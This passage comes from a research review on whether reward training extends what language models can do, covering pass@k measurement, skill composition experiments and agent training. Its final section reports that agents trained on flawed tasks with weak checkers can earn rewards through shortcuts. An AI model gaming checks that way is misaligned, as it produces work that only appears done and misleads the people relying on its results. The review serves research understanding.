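Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and P(yₜ) is the probability that the base model gives to each token in turn. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity, as the base model's own answers tend to. This test is weaker than the curves because it used only two problems and because perplexity averages over the whole answer, so one unlikely step may barely change it. In a 1,000-token solution, a decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

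### What a large k measures

Guessing can inflate pass@k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on a single attempt, but a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

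To check whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 school maths problems and to five of six AIME problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. They also removed multiple-choice questions from the picture tests, and found the same crossing on programming tasks, where a guess would have to pass every test. Guessing therefore seems to explain little of their result, although six AIME problems are a small sample.

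A more basic difficulty is deciding when a solution counts as "already there". A language model gives every text some probability above zero, unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. In that sense the base model contains every solution, including proofs that nobody has found. If it writes a particular solution once in a billion attempts, its pass@1,000,000,000 is 63%, but that is too rare to be a usable ability. Yue and colleagues kept k to 1,024 or less for practical reasons. Even then, someone must be able to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A proof checker can do this, but most questions outside mathematics and programming have nothing comparable.

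Yue and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely tokens at each step, roughly those making up the top 95% of the probability, so a solution that needed any other token could not appear at any k.

The same measure can also make amplification look like a new ability. If training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 50%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to nearly 100%, even if the base model already wrote the solution occasionally. When a model fails 256 times in a row, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still about 1.2%. A higher pass@256 after training therefore shows that the model can solve more problems in a practical number of attempts, but not that the base model could never have solved them.

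### Learning to combine skills

Some evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from longer training. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reward training can extend what a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues cite it as a more optimistic result from longer, carefully controlled runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

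Other researchers train models on artificial skills so that they know what each model has seen. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one such experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025). Their models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, but never saw the combination f(g(x)). Reward training then taught them to combine the functions, and what they learned carried over to new settings. If a model could compute f and g but not f(g(x)) before reward training, it has gained something, even though it already knew both parts.

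Combining skills may account for much of what people call a new ability. In the number puzzle Countdown, players combine given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 60 as (2 + 3) × (5 + 7), which joins two smaller sums. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree and tracks which tree shapes a model has mastered. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and with tree shapes they had not seen. They mastered balanced shapes, such as that of (2 + 3) × (5 + 7), earlier than long, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on shapes such as 2 + (3 × (5 + 7)), where the rest of the calculation sits to the right of each operation.

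However, models trained with rewards often fail to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), they scored well on pairs of maths skills tested separately, often above 69%, but mostly failed at problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found much better transfer when a model wrote programs that simulate moving objects. The model received almost no reward for a long time, then around step 200 the share of its programs that passed every test jumped to 70%. After training, it could also combine simulation skills, though it still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

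The paper attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to how the parts fit together. A programmer can often join two pieces of a simulation without changing either, whereas a hard maths problem may need a new idea to connect two familiar methods. This seems plausible, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

A model may need some experience combining skills before reward training can make it better at combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that first imitated solutions to two-part problems then learned through reward training to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had learned only the separate skills made no progress. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Practice on whole problems can also teach the parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained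 models only on chains of three functions. Adding reward training to imitation raised accuracy on the individual functions by 43.7 percentage points, and it helped far more on unseen chains than on familiar ones.

### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, separated the component skills from their combination in a more language-like task. They invented biographies so that no model could have seen the answers before, which is always possible with public maths tests. A question might ask for the occupation of a magazine chief editor's business partner. The accompanying passage names the editor, but the model has to recall the partner and the occupation from its training.

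Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights. One copy learned to imitate answers to combined questions, which require both recalling facts and using facts from a passage. It got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar, 76% when the chain was new but its relations were familiar, and 18% when the chain contained a relation that no training question had used. The other copy learned the two skills separately. It scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same three groups of combined questions.

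Reward training on a further 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the second model's scores at all three levels. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less, as did models that had imitated small numbers of combined answers, even though the latter started with similar scores. The model that had learned both skills separately did clearly better after reward training than before it, even with up to 512 attempts. For the model trained directly on the combined task, the scores before and after reward training became equal at about 32 attempts.

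The remaining errors changed as well. Before reward training, 86% of the two-skill model's errors began with a fact from the passage, on average less than a fifth of the way through the chain. Afterwards, 70% began with a fact the model had to recall, usually close to the end. The model had apparently become better at linking the two sources and now failed mostly at recalling facts.

Cheng and colleagues say that reward training creates new skills only if the model has first mastered the component skills. Their experiment is better evidence that the component skills matter than that the resulting skills are new. Before reward training, the two-skill model already answered more than a quarter of the combined questions correctly, averaged over the three levels, so it had many successful attempts to learn from. The gap at 512 attempts shows that training let the model solve more questions within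 that many attempts, but not that it completely lacked the linking method before.

### Three starting points

Qu argues that we can't answer whether reward training creates abilities until we know what the base model could do. Two measurements describe the base model's starting point on a given task. One is how often it produces a complete solution, estimated with pass@k at the largest practical k. The other is how reliably it carries out each component step when told which step to take. Qu uses the score on the weakest step, because one missing step can make the whole solution fail.

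These measurements separate three cases. If a model has the components and sometimes produces full solutions, reward training can make those solutions more frequent. If it has the components but rarely combines them correctly, the difficulty is composition. If it lacks a component, it probably needs new examples before rewards can help. Giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution can help tell the cases apart. If it then finishes reliably, its difficulty is with those first steps, such as choosing how to begin.

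Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The first operation turns 48213 into 82134, and the second then turns that into 12134. Three small models had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that included both kinds. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after the same reward training, averaged over three runs. Mixed examples are worked solutions that use both operations.

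| What the model had imitated first | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both separately, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
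| Both separately, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All the models in the third row could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from the rewards. Gemma, the exception, had also failed every new problem in 64 attempts each, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once. If it solved each of them only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. Reward training turned these rare successes into an average score of 47.6%. The apparent conflict between *Select and Improve* and the work of Yuan and colleagues might have a similar explanation, because a few lucky combinations during training could decide whether a model learns anything.

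The second row doesn't fit well with a strict rule that the component skills must come first. These models got at most 1% right on the second operation alone, yet they sometimes used it correctly within a longer sequence and improved considerably through rewards. The separate test missed a skill that the models could use in context. Qu therefore concedes that measuring the components hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of full solutions doesn't. The experiment also used very small models and two artificial operations. The component steps of an olympiad proof are much harder to identify or test separately.

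### When a correct step pays

Even a model with every component skill may receive misleading rewards. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified model that chooses one of several fixed skills at each step of its chain of thought and gets a reward only for the final answer. Whether training reinforces a choice depends on the ratio

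ρ = P(success if the model makes this choice) / P(success if it doesn't).

The expected update makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct sequence if every correct choice keeps a clear advantage throughout. The number of updates needed then grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length, so a sequence twice as long takes about four times as many.

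Many ordinary problems probably have this structure. If half of the solutions that would otherwise be correct still are after a given mistake, because the model recovers later or the mistake didn't matter, avoiding the mistake doubles the chance of success. Finding the parity of a hidden subset of bits is different. Suppose a model goes through 30 bits and decides at random whether to count each one. Any wrong selection gives the right final parity half the time, so a correct decision about one bit helps only if the other 29 decisions are also correct. The ratio is then 1 + 1/2²⁹, about one part in 537 million above 1. The transformers that learned hidden parities had seen intermediate answers during training, which a reward for the final answer doesn't provide.

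A poor base model can also make a good first step less likely to succeed than a worse one. In an example adapted from the paper, a question has two equally common versions, and the model answers by taking two steps, each either A or B. The sequence AA is correct for both versions, BB is correct for only one, and mixed sequences are always wrong. Suppose the model chooses A with probability p at each step. If its first step is A, it succeeds with probability p, because the second step must also be A. If its first step is B, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with A is therefore better only if p is more than 1/3. Below that, training drives the model towards BB, and its accuracy stays at one half even though it already knows the steps in AA.

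The theory can't settle the dispute about new skills, because it assumes that training leaves skills unchanged. It also assumes the model can retry each question until it succeeds, so it doesn't count the time needed to reach a rare success. It does explain how two base models with the same skills can behave differently after the same reward training.

### A few worked examples near the limit

Cai and colleagues tried to help models solve questions on which every attempt fails. They gave five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems that the model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these. The student model imitated the solutions, then went through ordinary reward training on problems chosen to suit its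 current level.

On three maths tests, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The new method solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

The teacher's solutions probably supplied part of the gain, since the method was designed to bring in reasoning that the student lacked. Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without the reward training, so the size of that part is unknown. Each model received only 60 to 103 examples, but each round targeted exactly what the student had been failing at. The result therefore doesn't show that rewards alone can extend what a model can do.

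The test conditions may also have lowered some of the scores. A model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, while an older general-purpose Qwen model reached 46.7%. If a limit on answer length caused this, part of the improvement might come from learning to answer within the limit. The paper's figures for first attempts are also inconsistent. One trained model scores 63.9% on a test in the main results but 46.1% in the detailed curves, although the two agree at 256 attempts.

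The effect of ordinary reward training varied widely around its average. It lowered one Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, but raised Qwen3's from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. The Qwen3 gain counts against a fixed base-model limit as much as any gain from the curriculum, and it needed no teacher. However, each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

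### Three routes to the same weights

Imitating people, imitating a stronger model (distillation) and training on rewards all adjust the same weights in the same architecture. These methods are likely to reach different settings of those weights, largely because their training examples contain different amounts of information.

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, each reward carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is nearly certain beforehand. A worked solution shows the model every step, including steps it would almost never have tried. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested, while a reward-trained version lost its lead when many attempts were allowed.

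Distillation doesn't replace reward training, though. DeepSeek-R1 owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning, so the student was partly copying the results of rewards given to a much larger model. The developer of the strongest available model has no better teacher to copy. The student can also learn the teacher's examples too literally. Cheng and colleagues trained their two-skill model on the same combined questions, either with worked answers to imitate or with rewards. Imitation gave the best results on familiar chains of relations, but reward training did more than twice as well on chains with new relations.

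One reason may be that the two methods correct different mistakes. A model trained to imitate correct solutions always sees correct earlier steps during training, but in use it has to continue from its own steps, which may be wrong. Reward training lets it practise on text it wrote itself. Cai and colleagues' method uses a few worked solutions to make success possible and many rewarded attempts to make it reliable. The agents that wrote multiplication circuits into Qwen didn't need the model to make any successful attempts, but they had to know the algorithm.

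The choice of training problems can matter as much as the method. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reward training on whole tasks also improves the separate skills involved, but that training on those skills separately may not be enough for the whole task. The paper recommends using more multi-step problems with checkable results, even though isolated skills are easier to supervise.

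### From small open models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the largest had 32 billion. Frontier developers train much larger models, which probably start with more of the component skills, and can sample many more answers per question. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts on average, a group of eight answers has a 0.08% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, whatever the scale, but which problems this puts out of reach depends on the model and the budget. Yue and colleagues' curves are therefore good evidence about the training they tested but weak evidence of a permanent limit.

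When reward training begins may also matter. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied it directly to models partway through their original training on text. This raised scores at both small and large k, whereas the usual sequence of imitation followed by rewards mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

Frontier models also increasingly work as agents that run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents of 2 to 27 billion weights that work through a computer's command line. The paper proposes that earlier training supplies skills, such as writing a correct search command, while rewards mainly shape habits, such as giving up an approach that keeps failing or checking a result before finishing.

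As evidence, they tried to use records of the agents' work to predict which runs had succeeded. Given one successful and one failed run chosen at random, predictions based on the agents' habits picked the successful one 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for predictions based on which individual skills were present and 50% for guessing. The link between habits and success was also stronger after reward training than before it. This is a correlation, and success may partly cause the habits, because an agent has more opportunity to check its results when the work is going well.

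Agents can also learn bad habits from rewards. Yao and colleagues examined a public collection of training tasks for such agents and found that more than 60% had at least one flaw, such as a weak checker or a description that didn't match the tests, so an agent could earn rewards through shortcuts. After they removed the flawed tasks and penalised repetitive behaviour, training on less than 30% of the collection produced larger gains than training on all of it. They also note that frontier developers keep the design of their training environments largely secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a frontier agent's skill predated its reward training, or how many attempts and worked examples the developers needed to extend it.
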